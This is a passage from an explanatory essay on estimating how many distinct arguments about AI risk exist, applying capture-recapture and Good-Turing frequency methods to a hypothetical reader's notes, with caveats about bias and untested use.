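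A more serious problem is that the estimate comes out too low if the two lists have a common origin. If both sceptics learned their arguments from the same blog, their lists might share 12 arguments, as in the last row. Judith would conclude that she had found nearly everything, when she had found most of what was on the blog. Fame also lowers the estimate, because well-known arguments tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

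The formula can also overestimate the number of arguments. If Judith listed arguments for danger and Owen listed arguments against it, they might share only one, and the formula would give 300. She should therefore make a separate estimate for each side, using people who hold the same position but learned about it in different places.

Another method uses only Judith's own record. Suppose she has noted 40 encounters with arguments about AI risk, and 12 of them were with arguments she has met only once. The chance that her next encounter will bring a new argument is then about 12 in 40, or 30%. This is because any one of the 40 could have come last, and it would have been new to her then only if its argument appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 12. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Turing. Good later proposed that self-improving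 machines could cause an "intelligence explosion", so some of the arguments in Judith's record probably go back to him.

The 30% applies only if she keeps reading the same way. Her friends could send her a new argument about danger every third day and never send a sceptical one. If she changed her sources, nearly everything might be new for a while.

Both methods come from ecology and statistics, where people can usually agree on what counts as the same fish or the same word. Readers should treat them as untested for arguments. Both methods also count a decisive argument the same as a weak one, so thirty missing arguments could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

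The second method may be most useful for deciding when to look elsewhere. If only 2 of Judith's last 40 encounters were with arguments she had met just once, she could expect about one in twenty of her next encounters to bring a new argument. This would mean that she had little left to learn from her present sources, not that she had mastered the subject. Her next hour would be better spent on a text that a sceptic had nominated.
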